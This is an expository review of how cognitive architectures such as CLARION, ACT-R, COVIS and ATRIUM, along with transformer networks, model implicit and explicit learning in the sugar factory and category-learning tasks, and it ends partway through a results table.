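Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, cite Berry and Broadbent's finding that people can learn to control systems like the sugar factory without knowing any rules in advance or being able to state the rules they use. They also cite William Stanley and his colleagues, who found in 1989 that what people could say about the factory improved with their performance but lagged behind it.

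One explanation is that people learn what to do in particular situations, such as hiring six when output is at 4. Previous output has only twelve possible levels, so for a fixed target, twelve such pairings can replace the equation. Someone who has learned half of them will do much better than chance without knowing anything like P = 2W − P1. The one-level tolerance also makes slightly wrong pairings useful.

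### The two levels of CLARION

Ron Sun supports his case for hybrid systems with CLARION, a cognitive architecture that has a neural network at the lower level for implicit knowledge and a set of explicit rules at the upper level. *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning* (Slusarz and Sun, 2001) uses CLARION to simulate the factory experiments.

The network has 168 input units, which encode the output and workforce at seven recent time steps. It has 40 hidden units and 12 output units, one for each workforce. The activation of an output unit is a Q-value, Q(x, a), which estimates how good it is to take action a in situation x. The network learns these values by Q-learning, a method that relies on rewards and doesn't need anyone to supply the correct answers. In its general form, the change after each action is

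ΔQ(x, a) = α( r + γ max_b Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) )

where r is the reward, y is the situation that follows, b ranges over the actions available there, α is the learning rate and γ sets how much future rewards count. The factory gives its feedback immediately, so Slusarz and Sun drop the term for the future:

ΔQ(x, a) = α( r − Q(x, a) )

The reward is 1 for an output within one level of the target and 0 otherwise, so Q approaches the proportion of times the action succeeds. If α is 0.1, the formula raises an estimate of 0.30 to 0.37 after a success and lowers it to 0.27 after a failure. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to move the estimate toward the new value, which also changes the estimates for similar situations.

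The upper level tests families of rules, starting with the simplest:

P = aW + b
P = aW1 + b
P = aW + cP1
P = aW1 + bP2

Here W1 is the previous workforce and P2 is the output one step before P1. The constant a can be 1 or 2, b can be any whole number from −2 to 2, and c can be −2, −1, 1 or 2. Replacing P with the target turns a rule into advice about which workforce to choose.

Each rule has a count of its successes, PM (positive matches), and its failures, NM (negative matches). Its quality is

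IG = log₂[ (PM + c1) / (PM + NM + c2) ]

The usual constants are c1 = 1 and c2 = 2 (Wilson, Helie and Sun, *The Action-Centered Subsystem*), so the fraction starts at one half and moves towards the rule's success rate. CLARION deletes a rule when its quality falls below a threshold, and moves on to the next family of rules once it has deleted a whole family. The thresholds presumably apply to the fraction itself rather than to its logarithm, since Slusarz and Sun list positive values such as 0.15 and the logarithm of a fraction below one is negative.

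The third family has only eight members, and one of them, with a = 2 and c = −1, is the factory's equation. Slusarz and Sun chose the families to match the relations used in the experiments. People start without this shortlist, so the simulation leaves out much of what makes the rule hard to discover.

To choose a workforce, CLARION adds the advice from the two levels:

v_a = 0.2 l_a + 0.8 q_a

where l_a is 1 if a rule recommends action a and 0 if not, and q_a is the network's Q-value. It then picks an action at random with probabilities given by the Boltzmann distribution:

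p(a) = exp(v_a / τ) / Σ_i exp(v_i / τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Slusarz and Sun set it to 0.01, low enough that small differences in v strongly affect the choice.

Suppose output is 4, the target is 8, and the half-trained network rates the wrong workforce slightly higher than the right one. It gives 5 workers a Q-value of 0.50, 6 workers 0.45, and the other ten options much lower values. Without any rules, the weighted values for 5 and 6 workers are 0.40 and 0.36, so the odds in favour of 5 are exp(0.04/0.01), or about 55 to 1. If a rule for choosing 6 workers now applies, that option's weighted value rises to 0.56, and the odds in favour of 6 become exp(0.16/0.01), or nearly 9 million to 1.

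More generally, a rule prevails whenever the network's Q-value for another action exceeds its Q-value for the rule's action by less than 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The network therefore doesn't necessarily determine four out of five actions, despite its weight of 0.8. Its connections start with random strengths close to zero, so its Q-values are nearly equal at first and even a poor rule can determine the action. But the network also learns from the actions that rules recommend. When a rule selects 6 and the output reaches the target, the network's Q-value for 6 goes up, much as the London visitor forms a habit while following the words on the road.

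### Explanation and instruction

Stanley and his colleagues gave people 200 trials in blocks of ten. A control group received no help, and an "original" group explained their thinking after each block. A "memory training" group saw twelve correct pairings of situation and response, and a "simple rule" group received the halfway rule. Some people ran the sugar factory, while others dealt with a simulated person whose behaviour ranged from "very rude" to "loving" and followed the same equation. They had to keep this person "very friendly" by choosing how friendly to be. The table gives the average number of successes per block of ten, for people and for the simulation by Slusarz and Sun.

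| Group | Sugar: people | Sugar: CLARION | Person: people | Person: CLARION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Original (explained their thinking) | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Memory training | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Simple rule | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

The model's scores differ from people's by about 0.36 on average. Both the model and people benefit modestly from explaining and more from instruction, but the model does not capture which instruction works better. People did better with the pairings in the factory task and with the rule in the person task. The model did about equally well with either in the factory task and better with the pairings in the person task.

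To simulate the effect of explaining, Slusarz and Sun raised the deletion threshold from 0.15 to 0.35, assuming that talking about a task makes people test more rules. With the usual constants, a new rule that keeps failing is deleted after its fifth failure at the lower threshold and after its first at the higher one. CLARION can therefore try and discard the wrong families sooner.

For the instructed groups, Slusarz and Sun wrote the twelve pairings or the halfway rule directly into the upper level before training. This gives the right kind of result, since an instruction can change behaviour immediately, but it skips understanding the instruction. The people in the experiment read or heard a sentence and worked out what to do, while the researchers did that for the model. Sun has since proposed putting language models inside CLARION, which might fill this gap.

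### When looking for a rule makes things worse

Berry and Broadbent's 1988 experiment also used a simulated person, but with two simpler equations. In the salient version, the person's behaviour depended on what the participant had just done:

P = W − 2 + N

In the non-salient version, it depended on what the participant had done one trial earlier:

P = W1 − 2 + N

Each version had an experimental group and a control group, each with twelve people. Everyone did three sets of twenty trials. After the first set, the experimenters told the experimental groups to search for the rule. After the second, they told those groups which of their inputs mattered.

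The groups performed similarly in the first set. In the second, searching helped people in the salient version but hurt those in the non-salient version. Both experimental groups did better than their controls in the third set, once they knew which input to consider.

Effort alone is a poor explanation for this result, because the same encouragement to think had opposite effects. People who search probably start with their latest action, the most obvious candidate. In the non-salient version this candidate is wrong, and pursuing it interferes with learning from practice. That is good evidence that deliberate search can compete with another way of learning. It doesn't show that the two store their results in different formats, since a single network could also learn less if its attention were on the wrong input.

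The order of CLARION's rule families is convenient for this experiment, because the salient equation belongs to the first family and the non-salient one to the second. A search therefore starts in the wrong family only in the non-salient version. To simulate the instruction to search, Slusarz and Sun raised the deletion threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 and gave the two levels equal weights, so a rule's recommendation adds 0.5 to an action's value. Since Q-values estimate proportions between 0 and 1, the network's contribution can hardly ever outweigh the rule's.

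Even so, searching had little effect on the model, which scored slightly higher than its control in the salient version and slightly lower in the non-salient one. Slusarz and Sun report a statistically significant difference only for the third set. The model reproduces the harm of searching much less well than the benefit of being told what matters, although the harm is the more distinctive evidence for two interacting processes.

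### Putting insight problems into words

Explaining their thinking helped people run the factory, but it can make insight problems harder. Most people can solve these problems but tend to get stuck until the answer suddenly comes to them. In one, a father dies in a car accident and his injured son arrives at a hospital, where the doctor recognises the boy as "my son". The answer is that the doctor is the boy's mother.

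In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) gave students six insight problems and interrupted them two minutes into each one. During the ninety-second interruption, some students wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, while others did a crossword. The students who wrote went on to solve 35.6% of the problems, and the crossword group solved 45.8%.

Sébastien Hélie and Ron Sun simulated this experiment with CLARION in a 2010 *Psychological Review* paper. The model solved 35.3% of the problems in the writing condition and 45.3% in the crossword condition. They explain the difference by incubation, which is progress on a problem while doing something else. In the model, the implicit level can continue processing the problem during the crossword, but writing about the problem keeps the explicit level busy and interferes with that processing.

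The match is within half a percentage point, but a second experiment by Schooler and colleagues counts against this explanation. It added a group that worked without interruption and solved 51.2% of the problems, compared with 47.5% for the crossword group and 37.3% for the writers. If the break had helped the crossword group, they should have done better than the uninterrupted group. Schooler and colleagues concluded that the writing had impaired performance.

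The timing in the first experiment also fits badly with incubation. Before the interruption, the students who would later write had solved 15.3% of the problems, compared with 21.7% for the crossword group. This early difference was not significant by itself, but it accounts for 6.4 points of the final 10.2-point gap. The students knew what they would do during the interruption, so those who expected to write may have started putting their thoughts into words early.

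Incubation may still occur in other circumstances. Schooler and colleagues note that their breaks may have been too short for it, and *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (Gilhooly, 2016) reviews experiments that support unconscious work during a break. Ball et al. also call the harm from verbalising "currently contested". CLARION could probably produce the same two percentages if explicit activity suppressed implicit activity and the break had no benefit. The close match therefore gives little support to Hélie and Sun's particular explanation.

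### Whether the factory model needs both levels

Slusarz and Sun describe the benefits of explaining and instruction as synergy between the model's two levels. They found that the model does better when its upper level is more active or contains correct information, but useful information would improve almost any model. The direct test of synergy would be to switch off each level in turn, and they report no such run.

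We can calculate part of the missing comparison for one condition. A program that contained only the halfway rule would score about 8.3 out of ten. CLARION had the same rule but scored 4.07 in the factory task and 5.07 in the person task, so something else in the model, perhaps the network or the other rules it was testing, kept it from following the rule consistently. This makes the model more like people, who scored 4.00 and 5.91 after receiving the rule. For an engineer, though, it is the opposite of synergy, because the combined system scores lower than the rule would alone.

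The evidence is somewhat better for another task, in which people steer a simulated submarine through a minefield. They learned less well when a second task occupied their attention. Wilson and colleagues describe a simulation in which CLARION's performance also fell when higher thresholds for learning rules made its upper level less active, without removing it. Sun and Todd Peterson analysed the synergy in 1998 and attributed it to the combination of discrete rules with continuous values, the combination of one-shot with gradual learning, and the way CLARION learns rules from the bottom level.

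That last source is largely missing from the factory simulation. In the minefield model of Sun and colleagues, a successful action by the network produces a new rule, which later experience broadens or narrows. In the factory, the upper level works through a fixed list of rules and scores them by the rewards. The network influences which actions CLARION tries but does not supply the rules. The factory results therefore provide little support for Sun's idea that explicit knowledge grows out of implicit skill.

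It also matters how many settings changed to produce the fit. These are the changes between conditions:

| Experiment and condition | Settings or knowledge changed |
|---|---|
| Stanley, control | Deletion threshold 0.15 |
| Stanley, explaining | Deletion threshold 0.35 |
| Stanley, memory training | Twelve pairings added to the upper level |
| Stanley, simple rule | Halfway rule added to the upper level |
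| Stanley, person version | Ten blocks of practice beforehand |
| Berry and Broadbent, first set | Deletion threshold 0.1; learning rate 0.04 instead of 0.1; momentum 0 instead of 0.1 |
| Berry and Broadbent, searching | Deletion threshold 0.5; equal weights for the two levels |
| Berry and Broadbent, told which input matters | Only rules about that input allowed |

Momentum carries part of one weight change over into the next. Slusarz and Sun took most of the other settings from earlier work and did not adjust them to fit the data. They made only one or two changes per condition, and adjusting one threshold could not produce all eight of Stanley's averages. But nearly every difference between conditions comes from a change the modellers made by hand, in a direction they expected to have the desired effect. If explaining had made people worse at controlling the factory, the modellers could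 have represented that with a different change, as Hélie and Sun did for insight problems.

### Remembering past trials instead

ACT-R, a cognitive architecture developed by the psychologist John Anderson, explains the factory task differently. It has a declarative memory for facts and episodes and a procedural memory for condition–action rules called productions. Numerical quantities determine which memories are retrieved and which productions apply, so ACT-R is also a hybrid system. But it has no separate neural network that learns the task alongside explicit rules.

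Lebiere, Wallach and Taatgen, in *ACT-R Symposium*, built a model that stores every trial as an episode. One episode might record that output was 3,000 tons, the model set the workforce to level 8, and output rose to 12,000 tons. On a new trial, the model searches for an episode that began with similar output and ended at the target, then repeats the workforce from that episode. It retrieves the episode with the highest activation, which depends on past use and on associations with the current situation. A poor match lowers an episode's activation, and random noise makes retrieval less predictable.

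At first there are few episodes to retrieve, so the model relies on simple heuristics. For instance, if output is too low, it keeps the workforce the same or raises it by one or two levels. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey had found that three heuristics of this kind covered 86% of people's first ten choices. As episodes accumulate, the model uses them more often and the heuristics less. It improves without forming a rule about how the factory works.

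Lebiere and colleagues compared their model with one by Dienes and Fahey, which also relies on stored episodes but keeps only the successful ones. The two models were about equally good at fitting people's performance over two phases of forty trials and at predicting how often people's questionnaire answers agreed with their choices in the factory. Lebiere and colleagues preferred ACT-R because it needs fewer assumptions. The Dienes and Fahey model, for example, stores an episode as a success if the output is within one level of the target, although the people in the experiment did not know about this tolerance.

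This comparison doesn't refute CLARION, because the ACT-R model was fitted to Dienes and Fahey's data, not Stanley's four groups. An experiment could compare the two models directly by changing the target halfway through. The inputs to CLARION's network don't include the target, so its Q-values would still reflect the old one, while a correct equation in the upper level would give the new answer immediately. ACT-R could use old episodes that happened to end at the new target. A person who had learned only which workforce to choose at each output would have to start learning again.

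### Implicit does not mean procedural

Slusarz and Sun suggest that implicit knowledge corresponds roughly to procedural knowledge, and explicit knowledge to declarative knowledge. This seems natural, since people can often state facts but struggle to describe skills. The ACT-R model of the factory doesn't fit this pattern, because it stores episodes in declarative memory but acquires them implicitly, as a by-product of doing the task.

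Taatgen, in *Explicit Learning in ACT-R*, defines implicit learning as the work of mechanisms that are always active, and explicit learning as the deliberate use of those mechanisms. Either kind can affect either memory:

| | Declarative memory | Procedural memory |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit learning | Storing an episode while running the factory | Adjusting a production's estimated cost and chance of success after using it |
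| Explicit learning | Rehearsing a fact in order to remember it | Deliberately working out an example that ACT-R turns into a production |

ACT-R also contains symbolic rules that people can't report. Its productions have variables, but Taatgen and Wallach explain in *Skill Acquisition* that the theory assumes people can't consciously inspect them. CLARION instead treats symbolic rules as the reportable part of the mind. Later versions of CLARION also separate the explicit/implicit distinction from the procedural/declarative one. They have a procedural subsystem and a declarative subsystem, each with an explicit and an implicit level.

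The fact that people can't explain how they run the factory is therefore compatible with a neural network, a collection of episodes or a set of inaccessible rules.

### One system with weaker and stronger knowledge

Other psychologists doubt that controlling the factory requires a separate implicit system. David Shanks and Mark St John argued in 1994 that many experiments had not shown that learning was unconscious. A test of awareness has to cover the information people are using, and it has to be as sensitive as the test of performance. Asking for the factory's equation fails the first requirement if people rely on pairings or remembered episodes. They may be able to report much of what they know if the experimenter asks what they would do when output is at 4.

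Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez proposed in 2002 that conscious and unconscious knowledge differ in degree. In their account, learning gradually makes a representation stronger, more stable and more distinct from others. A weak representation may influence a choice before it is good enough for the person to describe. This could explain why people's descriptions of the factory lag behind their skill, without assuming a second level that has to rediscover the knowledge in symbolic form.

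The effects of instruction are harder to explain on this view. The halfway rule helps people immediately, whereas a network that learns only by small changes to its weights would need many trials. A single-system theory has to add some way for language to guide behaviour at once, such as Smolensky's idea of storing an instruction as a pattern of activity in the network.

Behavioural evidence also supports two learning processes. In *Dual Learning Processes in Interactive Skill Acquisition*, Fu and Anderson had people learn sequences of actions that ended in feedback. People learned the actions closest to the feedback fastest when a second task occupied them, but learned the more distant actions faster without it. A single process that became weaker under distraction would not obviously reverse the order. But Anderson's own architecture can have several learning processes without dividing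 them between a neural network and symbols.

### What a fitted simulation can show

CLARION's fit to the factory data shows that a two-level design is sufficient to produce scores like people's, given suitable settings. To show that two levels are necessary, Sun would have to rule out every adequate design without them. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. If D is the data and A and B are two models,

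P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [ P(A) / P(B) ] × [ P(D | A) / P(D | B) ]

The last fraction compares how strongly each model predicted the data. If both predicted the data equally well, the fraction equals 1, and the data give no reason to prefer either model, however closely both fit. A model that could have accommodated many different results gives each one a lower probability in advance, so fitting one of them is weaker evidence for the model.

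A sufficient model is still an achievement, because until someone builds one, it may be unclear whether a verbal theory can produce the behaviour at all. CLARION shows that fast rule learning and slow reward learning can work together in one system. Its designers also had to specify details that a verbal theory can leave vague, such as how much weight a rule has against a habit. Because these details are explicit, readers can see that a low temperature lets the rules dominate early on, or that the right equation was on the shortlist from the start.

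Many other designs have also been sufficient for some tasks. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) surveyed 84 cognitive architectures and found that most of those developed since 2000 are hybrids, but they consider it an open question which kind of representation, if any, correctly reflects human thought.

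## Learning categories with and without a simple rule

CLARION nearly matched people's scores in the sugar factory task, but models with a different design also fit people's behaviour. Psychologists have looked for stronger evidence in pairs of tasks that look nearly identical but in which the same change in conditions affects people's performance differently. The best-known pair comes from category learning.

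On each trial, a person sees an item, assigns it to category A or B, and finds out whether the answer was right. Suppose the items are lines that come in four lengths and four degrees of tilt. In the rule-like task, a line belongs to A if its length is 1 or 2:

| Rule-like | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt 4 | A | A | B | B |
| Tilt 3 | A | A | B | B |
| Tilt 2 | A | A | B | B |
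| Tilt 1 | A | A | B | B |

Turning the boundary by 45 degrees gives the rotated task. A line now belongs to A if length + tilt is less than 5, and to B if it is more than 5. The dashes mark lines that fall exactly on the boundary, which this example leaves out:

| Rotated | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt 4 | – | B | B | B |
| Tilt 3 | A | – | B | B |
| Tilt 2 | A | A | – | B |
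| Tilt 1 | A | A | A | – |

Someone who keeps using length alone will get 10 of the 12 lines right. Adding length to tilt is a simple rule for anyone who has the numbers, but people see lines, and length and tilt have no natural common unit. Ashby and Valentin (2017), in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*, compare such tasks to finding tumours in x-rays, a skill that takes years of training and that expert radiologists can only partly explain.

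Some diagonal boundaries are easy to put into words. If the two features were the height and width of a rectangle, the boundary could be "taller than it is wide". *What's in a Rule* (LaShell, 2010) points to evidence that people may use two-feature boundaries as rules. Whether a task has a simple rule therefore depends partly on the learner.

### How COVIS and ATRIUM divide the work

Ashby, Alfonso-Reese and colleagues (1998), in *A Neuropsychological Theory of Multiple Systems in Category Learning*, proposed that two systems compete to control the response, a theory they called COVIS (Competition between Verbal and Implicit Systems). The verbal system tests one rule at a time. A person might begin with "A if the line is steep", keep that rule in working memory while checking it against the feedback, and switch to another after too many errors. The implicit system gradually learns which response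 goes with which region of the grid. COVIS places this learning in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. A rise in dopamine after a correct response strengthens recently active connections, and a fall after an error weakens them.

The systems learn at the same time, but only one can control the response. As Mcturk, Kalra and Minda describe it, the choice depends on which system has the greater value on that trial. In a version that Ashby published with Erick Paul and Todd Maddox in 2011, the verbal system answers if

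θ_V |h_V| > θ_I |h_I|

where |h| is a system's confidence about the item and θ is the model's trust in that system. The two trust values add up to 1, and the verbal system usually starts with 0.99. Its trust rises when its rule gives the right answer and falls when it doesn't. Suppose the verbal system's confidence is 0.4 and the implicit system's is 0.9. At the start, the comparison is 0.396 against 0.009, so the verbal system answers. If repeated errors reduce its trust to 0.3, the comparison becomes 0.12 against 0.63, and the implicit system takes over.

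ATRIUM, a model by Michael Erickson and John Kruschke, combines a rule module with a memory for individual examples. Kruschke (2009), in *Models of Attentional Learning*, explains that a gating network divides attention between the modules, depending on the item. If g(x) is the rule module's share for item x, then

P(A | x) = g(x) P_rule(A | x) + (1 − g(x)) P_memory(A | x)

The gate is trained on errors to favour whichever module does better on similar items, which suits categories with exceptions. Suppose short lines belong to category A, except for one that belongs to B. For that line, the gate might give the rule module a weight of only 0.1 and the memory module 0.9. If the rule module gives A a probability of 0.95 and the memory module gives it 0.05, the model's probability of answering A is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14, so it will usually answer B.

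Erickson and Kruschke tested people on new items whose closest match among the training items was an exception to the rule. People usually applied the rule, whereas a model that relies only on similarity to remembered examples should classify these items the same way as the exception. Other researchers have adapted such models to reproduce some of these findings, but Kruschke reports that follow-up experiments still favour ATRIUM, a model that combines rules with remembered examples.

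Both theories predict that people can easily switch between systems from one trial to the next. Ashby and Valentin know of only two experiments that tested this. In one, 2 of 53 people showed any sign of switching. In the other, which gave people more cues about when to switch, 51 of 123 succeeded. People evidently switch between systems less easily than either theory predicts.

A two-part model need not be a hybrid of the kind Sun proposes. The rules in ATRIUM's rule module, for example, are thresholds on a single feature, such as "length below 2.5", which one artificial neuron can compute.

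### Conditions that affect the two tasks differently

COVIS predicts that slow or missing feedback will mainly disrupt the implicit system, because dopamine has to arrive while the relevant connections are still primed. Anything that occupies working memory should mainly disrupt the verbal system. Ashby and Valentin list many experiments that fit these predictions, including the following:

| Change in conditions | Rule-like task | Rotated task |
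|---|---|---|
| Feedback comes a few seconds late | Unaffected by delays of up to 10 seconds | Worse with a delay of 2.5 seconds |
| Feedback comes only after every six trials | Unaffected | Worse |
| Experimenter swaps the response keys after learning | Unaffected | Worse |
| A second task occupies working memory | Worse | Affected less |
| Sleep deprivation | Worse | Affected less |

Tasks like the rotated one are usually called information-integration tasks. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that patients with Parkinson's disease, which reduces dopamine in the striatum, did poorly on one of these tasks, while healthy older adults did not.

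People learn the rule-like task much faster than the rotated one, but difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the differences between them. Doing a demanding second task at the same time impairs people more on the rule-like task, whereas if one system learned both, weakening it should do more damage in the harder task. Pigeons learn both tasks equally fast, which suggests that neither is inherently more complex.

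The pigeons do not show that people have two systems, however. Kruschke explains people's advantage on the rule-like task by selective attention. His earlier model, ALCOVE, has only a memory for examples, and it measures the similarity of two lines as

s = exp(−c (a_L × difference in length + a_T × difference in tilt))

where a_L and a_T are the attention to each feature and c sets how quickly similarity declines. Take two lines of length 1 with tilts of 1 and 4, and let c = 1. With attention of 0.5 to each feature, their similarity is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. If all the attention goes to length, it is 1, and whatever the model learns about one line applies fully to the other. In the rotated task, ignoring a feature loses information. Pigeons may just be worse at ignoring one.

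Ashby and Valentin similarly suggest that the advantage may not depend on language, since macaques and capuchin monkeys also learn the rule-like task faster. They speculate that selective attention is crucial. If so, the "verbal" system could be a way of controlling attention rather than a store of sentences.

The differences between the tasks also fade with practice. Ashby and his colleagues gave people almost 14,000 trials of one task or the other over 23 sessions. By the end, doing a second task at the same time disrupted neither, and swapping the response keys disrupted both equally. Ashby and Valentin propose that both systems train the same direct connections in the cortex, which eventually produce the response without either system.

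### Could one system explain the differences?

Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2011), in *Systems of category learning*, reviewed what other researchers had presented as the best evidence for multiple systems and found it unconvincing. One of their objections concerns what a dissociation proves. Suppose that a single resource r determines accuracy in both tasks:

accuracy in rule-like task = f(r)
accuracy in rotated task = g(r)

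Both f and g rise with r, but at different rates. A distraction that reduces r could then lower accuracy by 15 percentage points in the rule-like task and by only 2 in the rotated one. A single resource can therefore produce a difference that looks like evidence for two systems. Stronger evidence would be two conditions with equal accuracy in the rule-like task but different accuracy in the rotated task, since no single value of r could produce both results. Looking for such patterns is called state-trace analysis.

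In 2010 the same psychologists applied this analysis to an experiment in which a second task had impaired rule-like learning more than the other kind. The original data seemed to require two resources, but were consistent with one after the psychologists excluded people who had not learned the categories or had done badly on the second task. Three modified replications were also consistent with one resource.

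Other replications address an imbalance in the usual comparison, in which the rule involves one feature and the rotated boundary involves two. Charlotte Edmunds and colleagues reported in 2015 that people can learn both kinds of category better from feedback than from observation, although earlier work had found this only for information integration. In 2019 Mike Le Pelley, Ben Newell and Robert Nosofsky found that deferring feedback also harms rule learning if the rule involves two features.

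A single-system model still has to fit the data in detail. Nosofsky and Kruschke argued in 2002 that ALCOVE could explain the effect of a second task. Ashby and Ell replied in *Single versus multiple systems of category learning* that the only versions of ALCOVE that fitted people's accuracy wrongly predicted other features of the same experiment. The replications seriously weaken some of the evidence for COVIS, but they don't establish that people have only one system.

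### Grouping and mixing the examples

The order of the examples dissociates the two tasks more strikingly, because the same change helps in one and hurts in the other. People can see all the examples of one category and then all the examples of the other (grouped study), or see them in random order (mixed study). Sharon Noh and colleagues found in 2016 that grouped study helped people learn a rule-like task (effect size d = 0.47), while mixed study helped them learn a rotated one (d = 0.33).

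Here d is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.47 in favour of grouping means that a randomly chosen person from the grouped condition would outscore one from the mixed condition about 63% of the time. With d = 0.33 in favour of mixing, the person from the mixed condition would score higher about 59% of the time. Both effects are modest, but they run in opposite directions, which single-resource theories have difficulty explaining.

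In a two-system theory, grouping similar examples helps the verbal system notice their common feature. Mixing examples helps the implicit system, which gradually combines information from many trials. Ordinary neural networks generally learn better from mixed examples even when there is a simple rule, so they reproduce only the benefit of mixing.

### One network that learns in two ways

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, asked whether a single transformer could reproduce both effects by combining in-weight learning with in-context learning. They used an 8 × 8 grid of 64 items. The network studied 32 of them, 16 from each category, and was tested for generalisation on the other 32.

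A transformer trained from random weights, to isolate in-weight learning, learned better from mixed examples than from grouped ones in both tasks. With grouped examples, it learned category A and then forgot it while learning B, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. During the second group, B is always the right answer, so training pushes the network towards B and overwrites weights that it needs for A.

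To produce in-context learning, Russin and colleagues meta-trained a network on 12,000 rule-like tasks, all with grouped examples. Each task used two features from a pool of 200, with category labels assigned at random. They then froze the weights and put the 32 examples of a new task in the network's input. The network classified unseen items well if the task was rule-like, and did better when the examples were grouped. It struggled with rotated tasks.

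Finally, they let the same network use both kinds of learning on new tasks. Its weights changed more when its errors were larger. If the network gives the correct answer a probability p, its training error is −log p, and the resulting signal at that output has size 1 − p. When the examples in the input let the network give the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the signal is 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, the signal is 0.5, which is fifty times as large.

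With grouped examples of a rule-like task, in-context learning was almost perfect, so there was little error and the weights hardly changed. With mixed examples, the network did worse at first, but in-weight learning soon made up for it. In the rotated task, in-context learning failed, and the large errors led to much more in-weight learning. Grouping the examples in this task caused forgetting, so mixing them worked better. The network thus showed both effects seen in people, without a separate controller to select which kind of learning to use.

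The resemblance is only qualitative. Mixing improved the network's accuracy on the items it had studied because the network forgot severely without it, whereas people benefit only modestly. Russin and colleagues suggest that the brain reduces this kind of forgetting without eliminating it, but they leave open whether the remaining forgetting explains why people benefit from mixing.

### Coloured animals on a grid

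Their other experiment tests whether the network can combine what it has learned, using a task that Ronald Dekker, Fabian Otto and Christopher Summerfield gave to people in 2022. Participants learned where coloured animals belonged on a 5 × 5 grid. The colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other. For example, if blue means x = 3 and alligator means y = 2, a blue alligator belongs at (3, 2).

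People studied 9 of the 25 pairs, which made up one full row and one full column, and then placed the other 16 without feedback. In the grouped condition, they saw the whole row before the column, or the reverse. Of the 58 people in this condition, 47 (81%) generalised successfully, compared with 36 of the 60 (60%) who saw the same kind of examples in mixed order. The difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 37.

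A transformer that relied on in-weight learning could memorise the nine pairs if they were mixed, but it could not place the other sixteen. After meta-learning on 12,000 similar tasks, it placed those sixteen almost perfectly from grouped examples, even with its weights frozen, but it did worse when the examples were mixed. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning*, Ellie Pavlick compares the effect of meta-learning to learning board games, where the first takes a while but by the hundredth you can pick up the rules quickly.

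However, the new tasks were similar to the practice tasks. There are 120 ways to assign five colours to five positions, 120 ways to do the same for animals, and two ways to assign the features to the coordinates, so there are only 120 × 120 × 2 = 28,800 possible assignments. The network practised on 12,000 samples from this set, and the test tasks used the same colours and animals. The network learned to combine familiar parts in new ways, which is the point of the task, but it did not have to apply a rule to arbitrary new content.

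Language models are a useful check because nobody trained them specifically for this task. Russin and colleagues gave the nine examples as text to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, models from OpenAI and Meta that were already old by 2025. Both generalised well and did better with grouped examples. This shows that in-context learning with these properties had already emerged from training on text, though it is little evidence of what later models can do.

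Both language models did much worse on a rotated version in which changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates. Russin and colleagues describe this version as lacking a simple rule, but it does have an exact one. If the row and column meet at the red elephant, then adding and subtracting coordinates gives

blue alligator = blue elephant + red alligator − red elephant

All three locations on the right are among the nine examples. The models' failure therefore shows a bias toward rules in which each feature controls one coordinate. All of the transformer's meta-learning tasks had rules of that kind. Nobody has yet reported whether people, like the network, do better with mixed examples on this version, so an experiment on this would be a good test of the theory.

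### Flexibility and retention

When the network learns quickly from context, it makes few errors, so its weights change little and it may remember little once the examples are gone. To test this, Russin and colleagues blocked the network's attention to each example in the input with probability p_a. In the colour and animal task, working out a new location requires at least two examples, one for the colour and one for the animal. If p_a is 0.5, both are available only a quarter of the time.

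Raising p_a made the network worse at generalising from context, and it learned more slowly and made more errors. But it later remembered the studied pairs better when the examples were no longer in the input. Similarly, when people have to keep more items in working memory, they learn more slowly but retain more afterwards. Electrical recordings from the scalp also show stronger signals of prediction error when working memory is under load, as the theory predicts.

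This experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than a match between scores, because it directly changes the network's access to its examples. It shows that quick generalisation depends on attention to the context, but the network may not represent a rule, since blocking the examples would also harm a system that compared each new item with them.

### Where the grouping advantage comes from

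The main limitation of the study is that the network's advantage from grouping came from meta-learning on grouped examples. Its preference for rule-like tasks also came from the training data. Russin and colleagues confirmed that the training tasks determined whether the grouping advantage appeared. Their result shows that a network can have both this advantage and the opposite one, but it doesn't explain why people have it.

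The language models make this less worrying, because their training was not designed to favour grouping. Russin and colleagues speculate that relating consecutive examples helps in reading ordinary text. But people wrote that text, perhaps in an order that suits human memory, so the models' preference for grouping may originate in the brain. Russin and colleagues think features of the brain, such as how it maintains and updates working memory, probably contribute to the effect in humans.

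The advantage of mixing categories needed no such preparation, since it appeared in an untrained network. It follows from training one set of weights on one category at a time. The account of how the two kinds of learning interact also explains why better generalisation comes with worse retention, so it does more than restate the training data.

### People and transformers on the same task

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) compared people and transformers more directly. Across the experiments, 530 people saw an image surrounded by a ring of seven images and seven digits, and had to choose the right digit for the central image. During training, the ring always included a copy of the central image, and the right digit was always three steps clockwise from that copy. Participants weren't told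 this rule, but they could discover it, which corresponds to in-context learning, or memorise the digit for each image, which corresponds to in-weight learning.

The researchers varied how often images were repeated. The probability of the k-th most common image was proportional to 1/k^α. With α = 0, each of the 150 training trials had a different central image, while with α = 4, a single image appeared on 139 of them. Separate tests then measured whether participants could apply the rule to new images and whether they remembered the digits for old images when the ring gave no help.

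| Training | People's accuracy on new images | People's accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| All different (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
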